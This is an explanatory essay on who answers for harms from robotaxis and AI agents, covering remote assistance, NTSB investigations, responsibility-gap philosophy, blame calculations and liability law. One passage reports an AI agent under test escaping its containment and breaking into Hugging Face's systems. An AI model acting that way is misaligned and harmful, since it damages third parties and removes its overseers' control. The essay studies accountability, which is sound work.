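In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office reported the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo disclosed that half of its agents work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. It reported that its connection to the cars has an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for domestic agents and 250 for overseas ones. Tesla said its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, but gave no figure for the delay.

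All seven robotaxi companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars remotely. Waymo and May Mobility called this "confidential business information", and Tesla left the question out of its reply, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*.

For a fleet in a blackout, the rate of requests, which the companies did not disclose, matters far more than the numbers they did. The rate determines whether a queue forms, whereas a quarter of a second makes almost no difference to a car that waits ten minutes for an answer. Markey later asked NHTSA to investigate. Unlike a single senator, the agency has the legal power to demand answers.

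The companies have some justification for keeping secret how often their cars get help. Competitors could use the rate to judge how advanced a system is, and the public might misread it. A high rate may only reflect caution, as with California's old disengagement counts, although Markey's report treats it as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than advertised. Publishing the rate could also push companies to remove useful checks.

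Companies could instead report the rate to a regulator in confidence. NHTSA already accepts some confidential information in crash reports, limits what companies can withhold from the public, and publishes the rest every month. But it cannot share the confidential parts with state governments, so confidential reporting would not help the DMV or San Francisco's dispatchers. A better compromise might be to publish the longest wait and the largest number of cars that waited for help at once. These figures would show whether staffing was adequate without revealing how often cars need help on an ordinary day.

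### Air accident methods at a bus stop in Austin

Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and some road accidents. It is independent of the regulators and, according to Education Week (2026), has no enforcement power. It determines a probable cause and issues recommendations. Companies and public bodies with relevant knowledge can join as parties, but representatives of claimants or insurers cannot. Courts may not use the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes.

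The NTSB is now applying this method to Waymo's cars in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo's software update. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

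Investigators looking for someone to blame might not look beyond the agent's mistake. To prevent a repeat, they also need to know what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, and why the car followed advice that, by Waymo's account, it could have rejected. The agent probably had an American licence, having worked in Michigan, although Markey's report raises the possibility that they did not.

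The inquiry has already shown two strengths of the board's approach. The board could investigate an event without a crash, and it published the exact question and answer, a level of detail that San Francisco's supervisors never got about the blackout. It also had video from outside the company, because the bus carried cameras to catch drivers who ignore its stop signs. The school district is a party to the investigation alongside Waymo, so the company is not the only source of expertise.

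The main weakness of NTSB investigations is that they are slow. Koopman expected in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, whereas Waymo released at least two versions of its software between August and November 2025. A recommendation about one version could arrive too late, though one about training agents or checking their answers would still be useful. The board can also investigate only a few incidents, and it has no role in rents or hiring. A competition authority can investigate rents, but landlords have good reason to say as little as possible because it is looking for a breach of the law.

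The AI Act has the developer investigate first. The developer knows the system best but may prefer an explanation that blames someone else. A useful safeguard in Article 73 requires the developer to inform the authorities before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This need not delay an urgent fix if the developer keeps a working copy of the old version.

### Piecing together what AI agents did

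Suppose a traveller's AI agent asks a booking site's agent about the terms for cancelling a hotel room. The site's agent mistakes the question for a cancellation and reports it to the hotel's agent, which sells the room to someone else. The hotel's log shows a correct response to a cancellation, and the traveller's log shows only a question. To find the mistake, an investigator has to compare both with the booking site's log. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls reach. A single organisation's records don't fully cover these failures either.

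The three companies could make their logs comparable by attaching a shared reference number to every message about the booking. Each log would also have to include the full messages and actions, the organisation behind each agent, and the version of the model and instructions in use. The companies' clocks must also agree. Otherwise, the hotel's log might record the sale at 10:00:01.2 and the site's log might record the message that caused it at 10:00:01.5, so the sale would appear to come first.

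Even with complete logs, investigators might not be able to tell why a language model misread a question, since the same model can respond differently when it runs again. They could rerun the exchange many times, changing one message at a time, as Fish and colleagues did with pricing agents, but only if the developer has kept the old model.

Companies may object that shared logs would expose trade secrets and customers' private messages. Each company could instead keep its own log and give a neutral body only a hash, a short code calculated from the log's contents. If the company later altered the log, its hash would no longer match the one it had submitted, so an investigator could detect the change even though the neutral body never saw the messages. A hash cannot reveal an event that the company never recorded, but other companies' logs might.

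Financial regulators chose a central record instead. After the flash crash of May 2010, they took almost five months to publish their reconstruction, partly because the trading data were scattered across many firms and exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission then required exchanges and brokers to build a single audit trail that follows each order from start to finish. Critics have objected for years to its cost and to the personal data it collected. A central record of every message AI agents send would raise the same objections, so it makes most sense where a failure could spread quickly and do serious damage, as in payments. For hotel bookings, separate logs with a shared reference number are probably enough.

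## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

Even complete logs of what each system did in an incident may not settle who should be held responsible. Before the San Francisco blackout, engineers had designed the cars' confirmation checks, managers had decided how many remote staff to employ, and the state had set no limit on the size of the fleet. These decisions all contributed to the blocked streets, but nobody has shown that any of them broke a rule. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame in such a case. Computer scientists have taken up a different question and tried to measure how much each contributor's conduct mattered.

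### Why there might be nobody to blame

The argument for a responsibility gap has two premises. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. And nobody has enough of either when a machine keeps learning, or when many systems interact. Matthias made this argument about learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that a gap can arise without any learning, because a large bureaucracy can also produce an outcome that no single member foresaw or chose. They separate four problems that often go by the same name:

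| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain a decision to the person it affects | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why a program made a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | A benefits office whose contractor will not say why its software failed |
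| Active responsibility | People who accept a duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | A manager who thinks a product's side effects are someone else's concern |

Fixing one gap can leave the others open. If the diagnostic program gave clear reasons, the doctor could answer the patient's questions, but there might still be nobody to blame for a wrong diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to have a good excuse will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

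For systemic harm, the premise about knowledge is often weaker than it looks. Before some of Waymo's cars stopped on 20 December 2025, Goodall had calculated that a regional emergency could overwhelm remote staff, and Koopman and Widen had asked what robotaxis would do if traffic signals lost power. Waymo could therefore have foreseen this kind of harm, even though nobody could have predicted which cars would stop. It also controlled both the staffing and the software.

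The argument works better for the ten employers who share a screening model, since each controls only its own hiring and may not know which model the others use. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a gap defective and proposes replacing it with two, one about knowledge and one about control. Judging by the blackout and the ten employers, this would help, because the two kinds of gap need different remedies. An employer that lacks knowledge needs information about the market, while one that lacks control needs someone with authority over the other employers.

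### Replies to the argument

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who find them worrying. Tigard (2020) belongs to the first group, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older one about how far responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment. If they are right, discoveries about AI will not settle the dispute over responsibility gaps.

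Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept some gaps in responsibility. They compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this as long as engineers make the risk as low as they can, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes AI has settled standards of reasonable care, as bridge building does, when people still disagree about what those standards should be. For example, California does not require companies to amend their permits before enlarging a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

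*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps, because a machine can spare people the burden of a choice in which every option wrongs someone. That may comfort a doctor who has one ventilator and two patients, but it is little help with a blocked ambulance, where nobody faced such a choice.

Another reply is that a company that releases a system knowing it cannot predict everything the system will do has chosen to expose other people to that uncertainty, usually for its own benefit. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an AI agent that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person directed each one. But OpenAI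 had told it to attempt advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. OpenAI can fairly be asked to answer for those three choices. This reply is weaker against two landlords who each chose only one of the two pricing programs that together kept rents high.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that such cases have too many responsible people, not too few. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they met that obligation. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to tell them that the death had nothing to do with him.

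Other philosophers would say that the driver need not answer, because the accident did not reflect his judgement. Kiener's position suits systems that meet their specifications, though, because a company would still owe an explanation after showing that its product had passed every test. The position is less useful to a city deciding who should change what they do. A software tester and a chief executive would both owe an explanation, and although Kiener allows that a larger contribution may make the duty stronger, the city could not tell from this which of them should act differently.

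### When a group is responsible

The philosopher Christian List argues that a company can be an agent with its own beliefs, goals and ability to act, so it can bear responsibility that no individual member fully bears. He draws a parallel between companies and AI. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a critical comment on List's paper, he wants regulators to permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or if someone has agreed beforehand to accept liability for it.

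The comment objects that moral AI is still highly theoretical, so requiring it could keep useful medical tools off the market. It also objects that an agreement on liability would place full responsibility on someone who, by List's own reasoning, is not fully responsible, and that there is no obvious person to sign one. A company is made up of its members, and some of them run it, but nobody has that relationship to an AI system. This point is weaker for a robotaxi operator, which profits from its cars and can withdraw them at any time.

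In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) treat a company's moral responsibility as the combined responsibility of its members. They deny that an AI system can be morally responsible and warn that people could avoid their own responsibility by talking of transferring it to AI.

Either account of companies lets a city hold Waymo responsible for its fleet, but neither extends easily to ten employers or two landlords, because these groups have no common board and make no decisions together. If the landlords agreed to set up a body to decide their rents, the agreement would probably be illegal.

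### Blame for the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to assign, it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Elish found this pattern in the aftermath of accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She called the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for a failure can protect the technology and the company behind it.

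Porter and colleagues say the error comes from confusing causing a harm with being morally responsible for it. Causing a harm is necessary for moral responsibility but not enough. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI targeting systems, adds that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Devitt expects society to punish these soldiers after an incident, while the people who built and deployed the system do little to explain their own actions.

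A remote assistance agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, which helped cause the car to pass the bus illegally. Under Devitt's conditions, this causal role is not enough to blame the agent.

Even skilled and careful reviewers may not have time to understand what they approve. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) considers companies where AI agents write software and a person must approve each change. Suppose the agents produce 200 changes a day, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to understand one. The reviewer can understand 32 in an eight-hour day. Approving all 200 leaves 2.4 minutes for each, so the reviewer will mostly check that the automated tests passed. The company's records still show 200 approvals by a named person, but nobody had both the authority to approve those changes and the time to understand them.

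Romanchuk and Bondar argue that more automated tests make this worse, because they give a hurried reviewer more reasons to approve code without reading it. They see three options for the company. It can produce fewer changes, make someone responsible for whole batches of changes, or accept responsibility as an organisation and let the system approve its own work.

This argument rests on assumptions, not measurements of real reviewers, and it probably undervalues partial checking. If 10 of the 200 changes share a flaw, a random sample of 32 has an 83% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who studied the sample properly could honestly take responsibility for the batch, though not for each change in it.

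In San Francisco, the overload instead caused a queue in the street, because Waymo's cars waited for agents to review their requests and there were too few agents. If the agents had cleared the queue by approving every request unseen, traffic might have moved again, but the approvals would have involved no review.

### Measuring the part of each fleet

Causation is usually all or nothing, which is awkward when many people contribute. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility instead. It depends on how many other things would have to change before one actor's conduct became decisive. If k is the smallest number of such changes, the degree is

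1 ÷ (k + 1)

An actor who could not have been decisive under any such changes has a degree of 0. In an election won 6 to 5, each winning voter was decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In an election won 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before a given voter became decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

Suppose three robotaxi operators have cars stalled on the same road during a blackout. A has 60, B has 30 and C has 10, and 70 stalled cars are enough to block the road.

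- Without A's cars, 40 remain and the road is open. A is decisive as things stand, so k = 0 and its degree is 1.
- Without B's cars, 70 remain and the road is still blocked. If C's cars were also absent, B would be decisive, because A's 60 are not enough alone. So k = 1 and B's degree is 1/2.
- Without C's cars, 90 remain. If B's cars were also absent, C would be decisive, because it brings A's 60 up to 70. C's degree is also 1/2.

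These degrees add up to 2, so they are no use for dividing a bill. Kiener would not mind, since he holds that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does add up to 1. To calculate it here, imagine the fleets stalling one after another in every possible order, and note whose arrival blocks the road:

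| Order | Cars stalled after each arrival | Who blocks the road |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60, 90, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 60, 70, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 90, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 40, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 10, 70, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 10, 40, 100 | A |

A blocks the road in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. A third way to divide responsibility is simply by the number of cars:

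| | A | B | C | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How close the operator's conduct came to being decisive |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How often the operator tips the balance, over all orders |
| Share by size | 60% | 30% | 10% | How much of the obstruction the operator supplied |

B has three times as many cars as C, but adding either fleet to A's 60 cars is enough to cause a blockage, so B and C come out equal on the first two measures. Fleet size is a better guide when every extra car does the same amount of harm, for example by delaying a bus for another ten seconds. The Shapley shares would then match the fleet shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

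The results depend on details an investigator may not know. If it takes 75 cars to block the road, C no longer matters, because A and C together have only 70. The degrees of responsibility become 1, 1 and 0, and the Shapley shares become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The results also depend on what counts as a contributor. If each car is counted separately, 30 others must be removed before any one is decisive, so every car has a degree of 1/31.

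Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what the actor knew. They define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the actor should have expected before acting, averaged over the possibilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows who has the only live bullet. The marksman who had it has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thought the bullet equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

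Suppose C thought that if its own cars stalled, there was a 10% chance that both rival fleets would stall too, and that otherwise neither would. Its degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. If a competent operator would have known that blackouts affect everyone and put the chance at 80%, using that estimate instead raises the degree of blame to 0.4. Chockler and Halpern's formula works with either estimate, and they note that a lawyer would argue over which one to use.

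### Procedures that leave no one responsible

Two 2025 papers by Jiang and Naumov use a stricter definition, under which someone is responsible for a harm only if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever everyone else did. In the example with 60, 30 and 10 cars, A is responsible, because the others have too few cars to block the road without it. But if each operator has 40 cars, any two can block the road, so none could have guaranteed that it stayed open, and no one is responsible if all three fleets stall. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each operator's degree of responsibility would be 1/2.

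The rules for stopping a system can create a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have guaranteed a different result. A robotaxi service that stops only when its operator and the regulator both agree would have the same gap. If either could stop it alone, both would be responsible for letting it run and each could blame the other, a problem Jiang and Naumov call diffusion.

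Having people decide in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, can close a responsibility gap, because a later decision-maker may be able to prevent the harm. This does not help when clemency requires approval from both a board and the governor. The board cannot guarantee clemency because the governor might refuse, and the governor cannot grant it once the board has refused.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) looks for someone responsible for the gap itself. If a conference reviewer fails to read a paper, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible at a second level, for the fact that nobody is responsible at the first. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n people each act once in a fixed order and harm results, somebody is always responsible at one of the first n levels. In the example of three equal fleets, suppose the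 operators decide in turn whether to keep their cars on the road, and all three do. If either of the first two had withdrawn, the last operator could have kept the road open and would have been responsible if it did not. The first two are therefore both responsible at the second level.

Checking a procedure for gaps is easy when few people are involved. Three operators with two choices each have eight combinations, which fit in a small table. Twenty operators have about a million, and 100 AI agents have more than 10³⁰. Jiang and Naumov prove that writing the rules as a compact formula does not avoid this difficulty in general. If some widely held beliefs in computer science are correct, no method can check every such procedure quickly. A regulator could still check particular designs. A simple one, such as giving a single person the power to stop everything, has no gap, but it concentrates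 a great deal of power in that person and creates a possible single point of failure.

The definition is open to dispute. Jiang and Naumov base it on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which they credit to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. But Frankfurt stated the principle in order to reject it. He described cases in which someone acts entirely by choice while another person stands ready to force the same act if necessary. The first person could not have avoided the outcome but still seems responsible for it. An operator that leaves 40 stalled cars in the road is in a similar position if its rivals' cars would have blocked the road anyway.

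### Blame for the past and duties for the future

Responsibility can mean fault for something that has happened or a duty to act from now on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The person at fault may not be the one who should act. To keep the road open, the three operators must have at least 31 fewer stalled cars between them. A could achieve this alone, and it has the largest part in the blockage by all the measures. But if A's cars were taking patients to hospital while B's and C's were mostly empty, it might be right to ask B and C to withdraw 31 of their 40 cars, although neither could have opened the road alone.

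None of the calculations includes what the cars were carrying or what it would cost each operator to withdraw them. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a version of the underlying theory of causation that takes account of what is normal, which brings it closer to how people judge causes. Applying that version here would still require someone to decide whether 60 robotaxis on one road is normal.

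Deciding whom to count as a contributor also requires judgement. Suppose a regulator could have limited the three operators to 69 cars on the road and did not. If the calculation includes the regulator, the regulator's degree of responsibility is 1 and the operators' degrees stay the same. But the Shapley shares change to 5/12 each for A and the regulator, and 1/12 each for B and C. A's share falls from 67% to 42% although A did nothing differently, so every operator has a reason to add contributors. Whether the regulator should be included depends on whether it ought to have set a limit, which must be decided before the shares can be calculated.

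DeBardeleben argues that liability gives companies a reason to be careful when they give AI agents power over important systems, but that it affects an agent's behaviour only if the company sets up controls before the agent acts. He proposes that whatever suggests an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. A named person could be responsible for maintaining that separation, and investigators could later check whether it was in place.

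A regulator could likewise set the three operators' duties before the next blackout. If it divided 69 places in proportion to their present fleets, A could have 41 cars on the road, B 21 and C 7. The road would then stay open even if every car stalled. If A sent 60 anyway and the road was blocked, A would have broken a rule, and there would be much less dispute about who was responsible. Giving each operator 23 places would also keep the road open, but it would force A to withdraw 37 cars and leave C with 13 places it does not need.

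## Liability and compensation when the product met the rules

A patient who gets worse because stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance needs money for treatment, no matter how the operators divide responsibility among themselves. The fines in California's SB 1246 go to the city or county that sues, so the patient has to bring their own claim. The operator will probably reply that it followed every rule that applied to it.

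### Compliance as a defence in American law

In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey while the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing them. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs had heard the weather reports and taken shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that courts must decide what care requires, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

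In American courts, breaking a safety regulation is often enough to prove negligence, but obeying it is generally only evidence of care, because regulations usually set a minimum. Even if a robotaxi operator showed that California had set no limit on its fleet, a jury could decide that a careful operator would have employed more staff or found a way to reduce requests. The jury would not normally hear about software changes the operator made after a blackout. Federal rules of evidence exclude later repairs as proof of fault so that companies are not afraid to make them.

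Meeting the specification comes closest to being a full defence for military contractors. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The defence protects the government's design decisions, so it does not cover a robotaxi developer that wrote its own specification.

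Federal approval can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient injured by a burst heart catheter could not sue over its design under state law, because the federal regulator had approved the device after a detailed review. Vehicle makers get less protection, because under federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt them from ordinary liability. In 2000, however, the court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal plan to introduce airbags gradually.

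Some states take a middle course. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met the federal safety standard for the risk in question, but the claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. The presumption gives robotaxi companies little protection as long as the federal regulator relies on voluntary assessments of their driving software.

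According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the proposed RISE Act would shield AI developers from lawsuits if they published documents such as the model's specification and known failure modes, and updated them within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. The shield would apply only when professionals use the model, and a developer that acted recklessly would lose it. Disclosure would help those professionals choose a model, but it would not compensate their clients for harm caused by a flaw the developer had disclosed.

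### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows how a jury can find a company liable when no part has broken. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

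The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, which made it liable for about $43 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

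The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, as IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the appeals court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million.

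The verdict does not bind other courts, and few juries have considered the question because Tesla has settled similar cases before trial. The crash also involved one car and an inattentive driver. A claimant in a blackout case would have to show that the fault lay in how the fleet was staffed and designed, which is harder to explain to a jury than a car running a stop sign.

### The European test of expected safety

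In the European Union, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product, even when customers use it over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. As of August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and eight other countries had published bills, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The old rules still apply to products that a company put on the market or into service before the deadline, unless the company later modifies them substantially.

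Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product that complies with the law can therefore still be defective. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, taking into account the product's design, its foreseeable use and applicable safety rules.

The court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with this one. The directive's example is a smart home. A court might apply the same reasoning to robotaxis that share remote staff, since the operator knows that each car's requests lengthen the wait for the others. That reasoning would be harder to apply to rival fleets, because nobody uses them together in the ordinary sense.

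A recital adds that a product could be defective if it relies on an internet connection and becomes unsafe when the connection fails. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane because it has lost contact with its staff fits this description. In San Francisco, many cars probably stopped because the staff were too busy, not because the connection failed, although the harm to a patient in a blocked ambulance would be the same. But the directive covers only digital services that form part of a product, and courts have yet to decide whether staff who respond to queries from a car provide such a service.

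#### Presumptions that help little with a compliant product

Article 10 lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company withheld evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, if it broke a mandatory safety rule, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. The last two conditions rarely help a claimant when the product met the rules and worked as designed.

Such a claimant will more often need to rely on a further presumption, which covers technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. A patient might use the operator's records of waiting times to show that a defect was likely, and the operator could then try to prove otherwise.

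#### Two narrow defences

A company can escape liability by proving that a legal requirement caused the defect. Suppose a law required robotaxis to get a person's confirmation at every dark junction. An operator whose cars blocked a street while waiting for confirmation might have this defence, but only if the law left them no safe way to wait. An operator that chose to add the confirmation checks would not have the defence, even if the law allowed them.

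The other defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Goodall calculated in 2024 that an emergency could overwhelm remote staff, which would make the defence difficult for a robotaxi operator to use today. Countries are allowed to drop this defence, and Finland's bill does not include it. Inside Privacy lists nine countries that have kept it, including Germany and the Netherlands.

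#### Joint liability

Suppose defective cars from operators A, B and C together delay an ambulance, causing the patient €300,000 in losses. Under Article 12, the patient can collect the whole sum from A, which can then seek contributions from B and C. If C is bankrupt, A and B bear the loss instead of the patient. A court could divide the bill using a formal measure of each operator's share, but the patient would not have to wait for the court to do so.

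In Florida, Tesla owed only its share of the compensation, 33% of about $130 million. Article 13 of the directive does not let a company reduce its liability because a third party also contributed, so a European court that found the car defective could have made Tesla pay the full amount. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of it from the driver, who might not have had the money.

#### The losses that do not count

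Article 6 limits compensation to people, as opposed to companies or cities, and to death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a claimant proved a defect, the directive would treat some of the harms in the earlier examples as follows:

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient gets worse because cars blocked the ambulance | Yes | Personal injury |
| Food spoils in a home freezer after car chargers overload the street | Yes | Private property |
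| Food spoils in a restaurant's freezer | No | Property used only for business |
| Bus passengers lose pay because of a traffic jam | No | Financial loss without injury or damage |
| Tenants pay higher rents because of pricing software | No | Financial loss without injury or damage |
| Ten employers using one model reject an applicant | No | Financial loss; discrimination is excluded too |

Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, so an applicant who became ill after repeated rejections could try to claim for the illness and any income lost because of it. The applicant would first have to convince a court that the hiring software was unsafe under Article 7, which would be a novel argument.

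Claims for the excluded losses depend on other laws, such as discrimination law, which the applicant used in *Mobley v. Workday*, or a country's general law of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, partly by requiring companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reported renewed calls for such a law and discussed the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

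### What a company should have foreseen

Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, but the exact way the harm happens need not be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. Britain's highest court accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Likewise, a robotaxi operator could not excuse itself merely because nobody could have predicted which car would block which ambulance.

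*Locating Fault for AI Harms* (2025), by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, uses system safety, the field that produced STPA, to interpret foreseeability, reasonable care and causation in negligence. In a blackout case, a court using this approach would ask who could have limited the queue, what information they had about it, and why they didn't act. The claimant could then identify a fault without explaining why one car's software hesitated at one junction.

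The approach is less useful against ten employers, because none of them can see or control what the others do. The vendor of a shared model is a better target, since it knows how many employers use its product and can test whether the model keeps rejecting the same people.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, published a legal statement in July 2026 on how English law applies to unintended harm from AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. But a harm can become foreseeable as evidence accumulates. For example, Kim and colleagues' 2025 study of correlated errors makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have expected different employers' models to make the same mistakes.

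The taskforce also considered duties that a person or organisation cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital would probably be liable if an AI system caused harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in using the system. This could help a patient when the product met every rule, but only where such a duty already exists. An employer owes one to its employees, but not to everyone who applies for a job.

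### Proving that one contributor made a difference

A claimant must normally prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test fails in the example of three robotaxi operators with 40 stalled cars each, where 70 cars are enough to block the road. Any two of the fleets would have blocked it, so each operator could truthfully say its cars made no difference.

The taskforce sees no reason in principle why English courts could not apply the rule of "material contribution to damage" to such a case. Courts already use this rule in some claims over industrial disease and medical negligence. It applies when several parties each breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, although no one contribution is necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then has to prove only that a defendant's breach probably made a material contribution.

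The three operators fit this description if each was negligent. But if each had taken reasonable care, perhaps because it could not have known how many cars its rivals had on the road, the patient could not rely on material contribution. The taskforce's statement is also not law, though English judges have adopted its earlier statements on other technologies.

Proving that the delay caused the injury is also difficult. Suppose 100 seriously ill patients would each have a 40% chance of survival if their ambulances arrived on time, but delays reduce it to 25%. The delays cause 15 extra deaths, but 75 patients die in all, so the chance that a delay caused any particular death is 15 ÷ 75, or 20%. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would reject all 75 claims. Some American states allow compensation for the lost chance of survival, which in this example would be 15% of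 the full amount for each patient.

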